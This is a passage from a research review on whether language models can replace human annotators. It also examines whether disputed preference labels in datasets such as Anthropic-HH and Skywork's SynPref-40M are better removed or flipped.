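For a two-way choice, 62% looks poor, since guessing would give 50%. But the minority's votes put a ceiling on agreement with single people, even for a model that always picks the majority's choice. How low this ceiling is depends on how often two random people agree with each other. Call that rate g. The ceiling then lies somewhere between

g and (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2.

*TaP* gives 60 to 75% as the usual range for human agreement in earlier preference datasets. If people agree 60% of the time, the ceiling on a model's agreement with an individual annotator is between 60% and 72%; if they agree 75% of the time, it is between 75% and 85%. The ceiling is at the lower end if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper end if the majority is the same size on every pair.

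DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be close to the best possible score or more than 20 points below it. Gao and colleagues treat every vote as correct, so their figure doesn't show which. If people agree with each other 60% of the time and the majority is the same size on every pair, 62% agreement means the model picks the majority's choice on about 77% of pairs.

*TaP* shows how much agreement between models and people depends on the response pairs and the annotators. Its models agreed about 80% of the time with three doctoral students, who agreed with one another on 77 to 80% of the pairs of Chinese responses. Of the six models, DeepSeek V2.5 agreed with the students most, at 84% on average, whereas a much newer model managed 62% on Chatbot Arena. The students' task was probably easier, because *TaP* gathered answers from 65 models of very different sizes and chose ones that were unlike each other.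 The students were also probably more careful than Chatbot Arena's visitors.

Any judge that reliably picks the majority's choice will agree with people more often than people agree with each other. That is still useful in an annotator, and these results are among the better evidence that models can label preference pairs at least as well as a single attentive person.

### Labelling from a written standard

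The case for models as annotators is strongest when each label has a detailed written definition. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe content moderation work at Cisco AI Defense, which sells AI security products. They wrote a long document for each category of harm, with required elements, decision rules, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment document runs to over 300 lines. They argue that people can't keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition, whereas a model rereads the whole document for every conversation.

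Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) applied the same documents to 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. The table gives the share of conversations on which each trio failed to reach a unanimous label for the user's intent:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

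The difference is large only for non-violent crime. For harassment it is about two conversations. Three models with similar training can also agree on the same mistake, so their unanimity doesn't show that they were accurate. Better evidence that the models followed the documents more faithfully comes from the 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about intent. Berlin and Swanda reviewed these cases and found that people often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of judging each category separately. People also flagged things that looked harmful but that the rules excluded, such as death threats with no identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda developed the method, so their review deserves some caution, but the mistakes it describes are plausible for people working from a 300-line document.

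The documents also made models agree with one another more. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47.2 of every 1,000 cases when given only a paragraph, and in 1.5 when given the full document. Much of this improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target. This makes it somewhat less striking, because a rule that turns most doubtful cases into a "no" will raise agreement even if the rule is bad. Smaller models gained less. When GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus under the full documents, it flagged too much 93% of the time, because it matched harmful keywords and missed the exclusions that followed.

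Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clearer instructions had a similar effect in political science. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers and 13 models labelled the texts independently, using the same written instructions. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' average was 0.28 and those models reached 0.29 to 0.44. Another 165 people, recruited online, labelled smaller samples and agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

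For one task, identifying discussion of an adversary's domestic politics, the instructions were rewritten with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Human agreement then rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, but the two weakest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse than with the original instructions.

The human coders in this comparison were doctoral students who, by design, had no training for the specific tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more. The study therefore supports replacing an attentive but untrained coder, which is easier than replacing an expert.

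Nakamura and colleagues also found that models and people struggle with the same texts. In the more reliable studies, models matched a person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, but only 66% when they disagreed. This supports their view that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or rules, and that a model is not necessarily wrong when it differs from a person. Shared difficulties are a drawback for selection, though, because they tend to produce correlated errors.

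### Bangla comments and translation errors

Models did much worse at labelling hate speech in Bangla. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* tested 17 models on 5,000 social media comments, with six possible labels. GPT-4o Mini, for example, had an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of true cases found) of 42.4% on comments about politicians. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The study also tested whether a model's label for the same comment changed when the prompt gave the model a different identity, such as male or female, and found widespread bias of this kind.

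These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. The labels "harassment", "offensive" and "harmful" also overlap, which made them hard to separate. A low score in the study may come from the language, the labels or the models, and its results don't separate these causes.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, October 2026) tested four models on a scheme in which annotators mark each error in a translation, name its type and rate its severity. On translations from English to German and from Chinese to English, people agreed with one another on the overall score significantly more than models agreed with them. The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on Chinese to English, which did about as well as a person. All agreement, including between people, was well below 0.667, a common threshold for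 drawing even tentative conclusions.

Models fell furthest behind human annotators on minor errors. The F1 score for agreement on these errors was 0.33 between people and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people. For major errors, it was 0.45 between people and 0.43 between the best models and people. Models found mistranslations almost as well as people did but missed nearly all the punctuation errors that people marked. None of the four models tested was among the strongest of late 2026, and two ran with reasoning switched off, so a better model might close some of the gap. But as translations improve, a growing share of the remaining errors are the minor ones that the models label worst.

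### Which tasks suit a model

A written standard that settles borderline cases is the best supported of the features that might predict success, because Nakamura and colleagues changed the instructions while keeping the texts the same. Someone has to write the standard, and the model must be strong enough to follow it.

Expertise also matters, but it can vary from question to question within a single dataset. When Calderon and colleagues split the labelling of skin lesions into separate features, every model passed the test on the colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies meant to give emotional support to queer young people, all the models judged sensitivity well but failed on four of the other nine aspects, which often required more emotional or contextual understanding.

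Objectivity is a weaker guide than one might expect. The table shows six datasets from the AltRA-Test, with the lowest agreement that the margin allows and the range that panels reached with a model in them:

| Dataset | Human agreement | Lowest agreement allowed | Agreement with a model in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (sentiment in restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Scruples (moral judgments of real anecdotes) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.45 |
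| MultiPref (preferences between responses) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| Flickr8k (image descriptions) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.85 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.18 to 0.61 |

Every model passed on restaurant reviews, where the task is simple and people agree. But people agreed even more on Loneliness, and every model failed badly there. The best models failed by much less on Flickr8k, because high human agreement leaves almost no room for error. On moral judgments, which are highly subjective, the Gemini models raised the panel's agreement. High human agreement shows that a task has clear answers for people, but a model may still get them wrong.

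Language probably matters too, although the evidence is harder to interpret. The Bangla results come from old models, and Almaghout and colleagues found that human agreement is also much lower in languages with little training data, so the original labels may be poor in the same languages where the model performs poorly.

For subjective tasks, whether a model can replace human annotators also depends on whose judgment the labels are supposed to represent. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the AltRA-Test when the panels came from all the annotators. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators.

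## Removing or flipping disputed preference labels

Even a model that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another will dispute many labels in a preference dataset. To test how developers should handle the disputed pairs, Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, built a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They used a judge to identify suspect pairs, then trained one model with those pairs removed and another with their labels flipped. Flipping every disputed label amounts to letting the judge annotate the data, so this compares the same judge as a selector and as an annotator. They measured the quality of the trained models because the datasets have no trusted labels to check against.

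### The benchmark

PrefCleanBench covers 13 cleaning methods in three groups:

- **A language model as judge (two methods).** GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10 and disputes the label if the rejected response scores higher. The disputed pairs are then removed or flipped.
- **Reward models (six methods).** Two voting rules use six public reward models, each of which votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. One rule flags a pair when at least four of the six vote against its label, the other only when all six do. A third approach, the reward gap, trains eight models on the dataset itself and flags a set percentage of pairs where the chosen response leads by least or trails by most. Each of the three has a removing and a flipping version.
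- **Heuristics (five methods).** Two of these look only at the prompts and keep 6,000 of them, chosen for complexity or for variety. The other three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. One removes pairs by the chosen response's score, and two remove or flip pairs by the difference between the two responses' scores.

The four datasets differ in size and in who wrote the labels:

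| Dataset | Training pairs | Source of the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 160,800 | Crowd workers choosing the more helpful or less harmful response |
| UltraFeedback | 54,825 | GPT-4, scoring each response on four qualities |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 72,996 | People and models together, on harmful prompts written by models |
| HelpSteer2 | 8,677 | Crowd workers choosing among seven degrees of preference |

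For each version of each dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. They measured the trained model's average reward, which is the mean score a separate reward model gives to its responses. They also measured its win-tie rate, which is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o scores its response at least as high as one from a model trained on the uncleaned data.

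The win-tie rate counts ties in favour of cleaning, so it would be above 50% even if the two models were equally good. On UltraFeedback, all 13 cleaning methods had win-tie rates of at least 58%, yet ten of them lowered the average reward. A win-tie rate slightly above 50% is therefore not evidence that cleaning improved the model.

### GPT-4o as the only judge

| Dataset | Reward, no cleaning | Reward, removing | Reward, flipping | Win-tie rate, removing | Win-tie rate, flipping |
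|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 6.113 | 5.766 | 49.0% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.189 | 3.991 | 67.5% | 58.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 6.928 | 5.745 | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 | 5.300 | 47.0% | 51.5% |

Removal gave a higher average reward than flipping on all four datasets, and flipping always did worse than no cleaning. On HelpSteer2, removal also did worse than no cleaning, perhaps because GPT-4o disputed the wrong pairs. That dataset is small, but losing data probably doesn't fully explain the result, since both prompt heuristics cut the dataset to 6,000 prompts without lowering the reward.

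Removal was ahead on only two datasets by win-tie rate, but the average rewards are probably a better guide. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on the difference between two win-tie rates is about ten percentage points if the samples are independent, and only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is larger. GPT-4o also cleaned the data and judged the results with the same scoring prompt, which should favour flipping because the flipped labels are closest to its own preferences. As a check, two further reward models scored the responses, and both rated removal above flipping on all four datasets.

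### A committee of reward models

The next table gives the average reward for the other four ways of finding suspect pairs, first with the pairs removed and then with them flipped:

| Suspect pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by at least four of six reward models | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
| Disputed by all six | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
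| Lowest reward gap | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| Lowest difficulty gap | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |

Removing the pairs that a majority disputed gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. It also had higher win-tie rates, from 65% to 77%, than keeping those pairs and flipping their labels.

Including the GPT-4o results, removal gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal improved on the uncleaned data in 13 of the 20 cases, and flipping did so in three. One would expect this pattern if disputed labels are wrong more often than the average label but still correct more than half the time.

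The unanimously disputed labels in Anthropic-HH are the clearest exception. Flipping them raised the reward to 6.842, compared with 6.278 for removing them, and the two additional reward models also scored flipping higher. An earlier study from the same group, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024), suggests why. About 7% of the Anthropic-HH labels were disputed by all eight reward models in that study, and people who read a sample of these pairs found the rejected response more appropriate in most cases. Flipping such labels therefore corrects more labels than it makes wrong, as it also did in one stage of the later Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline.

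That study trained the same base model with DPO and used the same reward model for scoring. Without cleaning, the average reward was 5.30.

| Suspect pairs in Anthropic-HH | Reward, removing | Reward, flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed by all eight reward models (7% of pairs) | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| Those, plus pairs with low agreement (26% of pairs) | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| Disputed by the single most accurate reward model | 7.22 | 6.96 |
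| Disputed by GPT-4o | 6.53 | 5.86 |

The two studies' results agree for GPT-4o and for unanimous disputes, but not for broader committee disputes, where flipping beat removal by 0.26 in the earlier study and trailed it by 0.28 in the later one. Neither gap means much alone, because the uncleaned model scored 5.30 in one study and 6.00 in the other with nearly identical training settings.

The earlier results also cast some doubt on whether a committee filters better because it has more members, since removing what one good reward model disputed worked about as well as removing what the committee disputed. PrefCleanBench compares GPT-4o with six reward models, so the judges differ in kind as well as number. The scoring models are reward models too, and may favour data that similar models selected. At least one committee member, ArmoRM, had trained on data from three of the four datasets,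 so it may have learned some of the errors it was meant to catch.

The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to explain. The pairs disputed by all six reward models are a subset of those disputed by a majority. Yet removing only the unanimous disputes roughly halved the average reward, while removing all the majority disputes raised it by a third. The drop also appeared with the additional reward models, so it isn't specific to one scorer, but the win-tie rate for removing the unanimous disputes was an unremarkable 52.5%. Label accuracy alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. Something may have gone wrong in training, and repeated runs would be needed to find out. The very large advantage of removing majority disputes over flipping them on this dataset therefore deserves little weight.

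There is much firmer evidence that majority removal is better than no cleaning. Yeh and Li compared the two using DPO and seven other preference-training algorithms, and removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With four other base models, it did so in 11 of 16 cases, including all eight on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. They did not repeat these tests with flipping, so the comparison between removal and flipping rests on one base model and one algorithm.

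### Bad prompts and pairs with two bad responses

Yeh and Li argue that flipping does poorly because many disputed pairs have problems that no label can fix. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up. Flipping also introduced errors, because some flagged pairs already had correct labels.

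In other pairs both responses are bad. For example, Anthropic-HH contains prompts where both responses give usable advice on cheating in an exam, and the original workers had to choose one as better. Yeh and colleagues let their own annotators answer "both are bad". Where the annotators agreed on that answer, the sources of unreliability were harmful suggestions in both responses (39%), false or irrelevant content in both (36%) and differing criteria (25%). The researchers recommend giving crowd workers the same option, so that developers can drop these pairs from the start.

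Counting labels as correct or wrong leaves out pairs in which both responses are bad, because it assumes that one response deserves to be preferred. These pairs also do harm before DPO begins, since the first stage of training teaches the model to imitate whichever response is labelled "chosen". Flipping the label only makes the model imitate the other bad response, whereas removing the pair keeps both out of training.

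The prompt heuristics give this explanation some support. They use neither the labels nor the responses, and on Anthropic-HH they kept 6,000 prompts from a dataset of 160,800 pairs. But they raised the average reward there to 6.720 and 6.770, more than GPT-4o did by removing disputed pairs, and they also improved on uncleaned data for PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Much of the benefit of cleaning in this benchmark may therefore come from better prompts, which makes the results weaker evidence that selection does better because it produces more accurate labels. Removing the same number of pairs at random would have been a useful control, but none of the 13 methods does this.

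Yeh and colleagues tried to match the treatment to the problem by flipping the unanimous disputes, removing low-agreement pairs from the harmlessness half of the data, where both responses were often bad, and keeping everything else. The average reward was 7.32, compared with 7.14 for removing both groups throughout the dataset and 7.40 for flipping both. The method is sensible, but on this measure it did worse than simply flipping both groups.

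Yeh and Li also use pairs with two bad responses to explain the committee's advantage. They compared 50 Anthropic-HH pairs that only GPT-4o had flagged with 50 that only the committee had flagged, and found that these disagreements usually involved responses of similar quality. They argue that if both responses are harmful, a single judge forced to choose will side with the original label about half the time and keep the pair, whereas a committee's mixed votes make removal more likely.

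The voting rule has the opposite effect. If six reward models each guessed, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time (22 of 64 combinations), and a three-three split keeps the pair. A single guessing judge would remove half of these pairs. The committee could still remove more of them than GPT-4o if GPT-4o gave both responses the same score on more than 31% of such pairs, because a tie also leaves the original label in place. A simpler explanation for the committee's success is that a majority of several fairly good judges makes fewer mistakes than one judge.

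### Removing 10% to 40% of the data

The reward gap and the difficulty gap rank pairs from most to least suspect, so a developer can choose how many to drop. The table gives the average reward at four settings:

| Dataset and ranking | No cleaning | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, reward gap | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
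| Anthropic-HH, difficulty gap | 6.001 | 6.060 | 5.784 | 5.817 | 5.798 |
| UltraFeedback, reward gap | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| UltraFeedback, difficulty gap | 4.109 | 4.165 | 3.719 | 3.708 | 3.992 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reward gap | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, difficulty gap | 6.318 | 7.105 | 6.322 | 6.929 | 6.719 |
| HelpSteer2, reward gap | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |
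| HelpSteer2, difficulty gap | 6.509 | 5.814 | 6.561 | 6.750 | 6.705 |

Yeh and Li put the best rate between 20% and 30%, close to earlier estimates of the noise in Anthropic-HH. The win-tie rates fit this reasonably well, peaking in that range in five of the eight rows. The average rewards fit it poorly, peaking in that range in only three rows and at 10% in four.

The rewards also rise and fall in ways that are hard to attribute to the data. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% by reward gap lowered the reward by 0.85 points, and removing another 10% brought it back up by as much. If swings of this size can come from chance in training, so can several of the differences between removing and flipping. The table shows fairly well that a developer can often discard 40% of a preference dataset with little loss of reward, but it doesn't identify a best rate. On UltraFeedback, however, the reward fell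 further as more data was removed by reward gap.

### Flipping during training

Some newer methods reverse labels without committing to a fixed set of flips. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) argue that filtering wastes mislabelled pairs, which are still informative if the model can identify the mistake. Their method uses no outside judge. It begins with ordinary DPO, then measures how strongly the model in training favours the chosen response in each pair, relative to other recent pairs. It uses this measurement to divide the pair's weight between the original label, the reversed label and a tie. The tie discourages a strong preference either way. When the evidence is unclear, the method stays close to ordinary DPO.

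A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way won 59.0% of comparisons with an ordinary DPO model, averaged over four test sets. Removing the option to reverse labels lowered the figure to 51.6%, and removing the tie option lowered it to 57.6%. Removing both safeguards, the initial period of ordinary DPO and the check on confidence, lowered it most, to 48.9%, which is worse than making no corrections. Cho and colleagues chose these four test sets because they showed the clearest differences, and on two others the full method lost to ordinary DPO.

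They also compared PLC-DPO with ROPO, which can discard a pair but can't reverse it. Models trained with the two methods on UltraFeedback without added noise had similar results, averaging 60.7% and 59.6%. Over a wider set of 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% and ROPO 46.7%. This is good evidence that reversing labels can help, although the methods differ in other respects.

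It is less clear that the gains come from finding mislabelled pairs. When Cho and colleagues deliberately flipped 20% of the labels, the method gave more weight to reversing a flipped pair than an unflipped one only about 73% of the time. When they flipped 5%, it put 26.5% of its total weight on reversed labels. Errors already in the data may account for part of that, but some of the gains probably come from restraining DPO in general.

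*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 1, which keeps the label, and 0, which reverses it. A pair with a weight of one half has no effect on training, much as if it had been removed. When Luo et al. trained a language model, they reduced the weight of suspect pairs but did not reverse them, because at most half of the pairs the method flagged had flipped labels, too few for reversal to help.

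They also prove a limit on how well any method can detect flips when each pair has a single label. Suppose 75% of people prefer response A, and the label favours B. The label could have been flipped, or it could be the honest choice of someone in the minority. Even a detector that knows the 75% figure will be wrong a quarter of the time if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common. Accurate detection is possible only for pairs on which people overwhelmingly agree. If people are more divided on a fixed share of the pairs, the chance of identifying every flipped label falls towards zero as the dataset grows.

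## Curating 40 million preference pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2

Luo and colleagues chose not to reverse suspect labels, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reversed about 14 million and got a better reward model than from filtering alone. Their original labels were probably much worse than Luo's, and the reward models they used to flag suspect labels had been trained on data that people had carefully checked.

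Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI began with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, a collection they named SynPref-40M. In over 99% of the pairs, language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both, and models probably wrote many of the original labels too. A two-stage pipeline kept 26 million pairs. The researchers trained seven reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs. They trained an eighth on all 40 million, after flipping the labels of the 14 million pairs the pipeline had rejected.

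### Stage one: labels from people and guided models

The first stage covered 80,000 seed pairs and then fewer than a million more. It works as follows:

1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what qualities a good response would have, and a guideline for choosing between the two responses. This is annotation, although the models do not yet choose a response.
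2. People label some of the pairs using these guidelines. They may consult search engines and leading language models but must not leave the decision to a model, and they discard pairs they can't decide. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels.
3. The researchers train a reward model on silver labels, which come from language models, and test it on the gold ones. For each pair they compute p = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), the probability that the reward model assigns to the label being right.
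4. A search finds unchecked pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. It fetches eight if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up, which means four when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9. The reward model only steers the search here, and neither accepts nor writes labels.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, acting as annotators. Each prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with human labels, and presents the two responses in random order. Each model answers several times, and the pipeline combines the answers within each model and then across models. People label some pairs too, and the cycle returns to step 3.

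The models in step 5 label pairs as annotators would, without seeing the original labels, but the pipeline uses the new labels only to select pairs for the filtered dataset. A pair stays in if its new label matches the original and goes into a discard pile if it doesn't.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or 0.2 to 0.3% of the pool. To save time, the annotators had language models mark the responses to many objective questions as correct or incorrect before a person read them. The gold labels therefore partly reflect language models' judgments, so comparing them with a language model's labels will tend to favour the model.

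### Stage two: filtering by reward models

For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, Liu and colleagues relied mainly on two reward models. One was the best model from stage one, trained on silver labels, and the other was the gold reward model, trained only on labels that people had verified.

The best reward model first scores every pair. The language models relabel only the pairs where its scores contradict the original label, again with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The pipeline then keeps the original label only if it matches the gold reward model's scores and either the best reward model's scores or the language models' new label.

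The language models annotate the disputed pairs, but each new label counts as evidence for or against the original label, so the stage as a whole is selection. It becomes annotation only if the discarded pairs are put back into the data with their labels flipped.

About 5 million pairs passed this test without any labelling by a language model, because both reward models agreed with the original label. The paper doesn't give a similar breakdown for the rest. But the gold reward model checks every pair, and the other reward model determines which pairs need labelling by a language model, so the results are mainly evidence about trained reward models as selectors. A developer who only prompts an existing model to filter a dataset shouldn't expect the same results.

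### Human agreement with kept and flipped labels

To test the second stage, people judged random samples of the pairs that the filter had kept and of those it had flipped. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with two older Skywork reward models as the filter:

| Reward model used as the filter | Kept labels that people agreed with | Flipped labels that people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
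| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from stage one | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold reward model | 86% | 92% |

The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper doesn't report how many pairs people checked. With 100 pairs in each group, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points on the 86% and five on the 92%. That would be enough to show that the new filter is better than the old ones, but not that its flipped labels are more accurate than its kept ones.

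Using both older models was no better than using the larger one alone. Skywork had trained them on the same small dataset, so they probably shared many errors. The gold reward model did nearly as well alone as in combination, which suggests that most of the improvement came from training on human-verified labels.

The table also shows that the value of flipping depends on the filter. With the older 8-billion-parameter model, removing the disputed pairs leaves labels that are 69% accurate. Putting those pairs back with flipped labels must lower accuracy, because only 57% of the flipped labels are right. With the combined filter, putting the flipped pairs back raises accuracy from 86% towards 92%.

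If the split between kept and flipped pairs was the same here as in the whole collection, people would have agreed with about 59% of the original labels (0.65 × 86% + 0.35 × 8%) and about 88% of the filter's labels (0.65 × 86% + 0.35 × 92%). The filter was therefore about as accurate at labelling pairs as at selecting them, and possibly slightly more accurate.

This fits with correlated errors. If an 88% accurate filter and 59% accurate labels had independent errors, they would agree on 57% of the pairs, and about 91% of those labels would be right. In fact the filter kept 65% of the pairs, and 86% of those labels were right, so it probably repeated enough of the labels' mistakes to cancel the usual advantage of selection.

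### Filtering with and without human guidance

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the pipeline by training reward models on different versions of the data. They scored these models on public benchmarks, which mostly test how often a reward model ranks the better response first.

The first iteration of stage one tests an ordinary language-model filter most directly. The researchers added a random sample of unchecked pairs to the seed data and filtered it in several ways. Filtering by language models without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which the researchers say may be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Retrieved human examples added 0.9 points over plain language-model annotation. The paper is not entirely clear about the baseline for each gain, so the gains are hard to compare exactly, but the language-model filter without human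 examples clearly helped least.

Human filtering appeared to work best when annotators had detailed guidelines and good tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their filtering raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding model-written descriptions and guidelines brought it to 72.1, and adding search engines and language models as well brought it to 74.2. Each condition used a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on those subsets before filtering had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be chance and is little evidence for unaided human judgment.

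A comparison with the gold labels gives a similar picture:

| Who labels the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved human examples | 93% | 84% |

The guided models agreed with the gold labels more often than unaided people did. Some of that advantage is probably because people made the gold labels with help from similar models and the same model-written guidelines. But guidance improved the models' agreement by 18 points on objective pairs and 21 on subjective ones, which is hard to attribute to that shared help alone.

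The unguided filter's small effect is somewhat surprising. Language models alone matched the gold labels on about 72% of pairs, after weighting the two groups by their shares of the collection. The original labels were 59% accurate, so if the models' errors had been independent of the errors in those labels, filtering would have raised accuracy to about 79%. That gain should have been visible in the trained model. Liu and colleagues suggest that their judges may have been too weak, but correlated errors are at least as likely an explanation. If language models wrote many of the original labels, judgments from similar models would add little information.

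A longer experiment, on an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, followed the data through eight iterations. The unguided version used a reward model and language models to filter the data but gave them no human-labelled examples. The table shows the average score for some of the iterations:

| Iteration | Original labels | Guided, removing | Guided, flipping | Unguided, removing | Unguided, flipping |
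|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, flipping the disputed labels scored two to just over five points higher than removing them at every iteration. Without guidance, flipping scored lower at seven of the nine measurements, including the seed data, and never gained more than 0.3 points. This is the paper's best evidence on when flipping works, because both versions start from the same pairs and differ mainly in the quality of the judgments used to dispute the labels.

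Adding more data did not make up for a lack of better labels. Training on an additional 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the seed data. In a separate test, a reward model trained on all the popular public preference datasets together scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. In contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

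The earlier rule for estimating how many perfect labels a noisy set is worth helps explain this. If the original labels are only 59% accurate, 12 million of them are worth fewer than 400,000 perfect labels. They are probably worth even less, since their errors are unlikely to be random.

*RLTHF* divides the work differently. A language model first labels the whole dataset, then a reward model selects the pairs that the language model probably mislabelled, and people correct them. On two datasets, this matched full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human effort.

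### Why flipping the discarded pairs raised the score

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million kept pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding the other 14 million pairs with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6, with gains on all seven:

| Benchmark | 26 million kept pairs | With 14 million flipped pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
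| PPE Preference | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 83.4 |

The simplest explanation is that most of the flipped labels were right. If people agree with 92% of them, flipping corrected more than eleven labels for each one it made wrong. The dataset also grew by more than half without losing accuracy. By the same rule of thumb as before, the 26 million kept labels are about as useful as 13 million perfect ones, and the full set, including the flipped labels, is about as useful as 23 million.

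The flipped pairs may also have taught the model a preference that the kept pairs could not, for substance over polish. On the hard section of RM-Bench, where the better response is less polished than the worse one, the score rose from 86.5 to 93.5. It rose by only 1.9 points when the two responses had similar style and 0.6 when style favoured the better one. If the original labels often preferred polish to substance, the filter would have discarded many of the pairs where the two conflict, and flipping would have restored them with the correct label. This explanation fits the pattern of gains well, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

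Flipping labels requires a filter to be right in more than half of its disagreements with them. All the filters that people checked met this condition, though the older 8-billion-parameter model did so only narrowly. In PrefCleanBench, flipping did worse than no cleaning when GPT-4o was the judge. This does not conflict with the results here, because GPT-4o had no human-labelled examples to guide it and PrefCleanBench's original labels may well have been better.

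Before flipping any labels, a developer can check how often the filter is right by having people label a random sample of the disputed pairs without seeing either existing label. Thirty pairs would usually be enough to tell a filter that is right in 92% of disputes from one that is right in half. Telling 57% from half would take several hundred pairs, but flipping would bring little benefit in that case.

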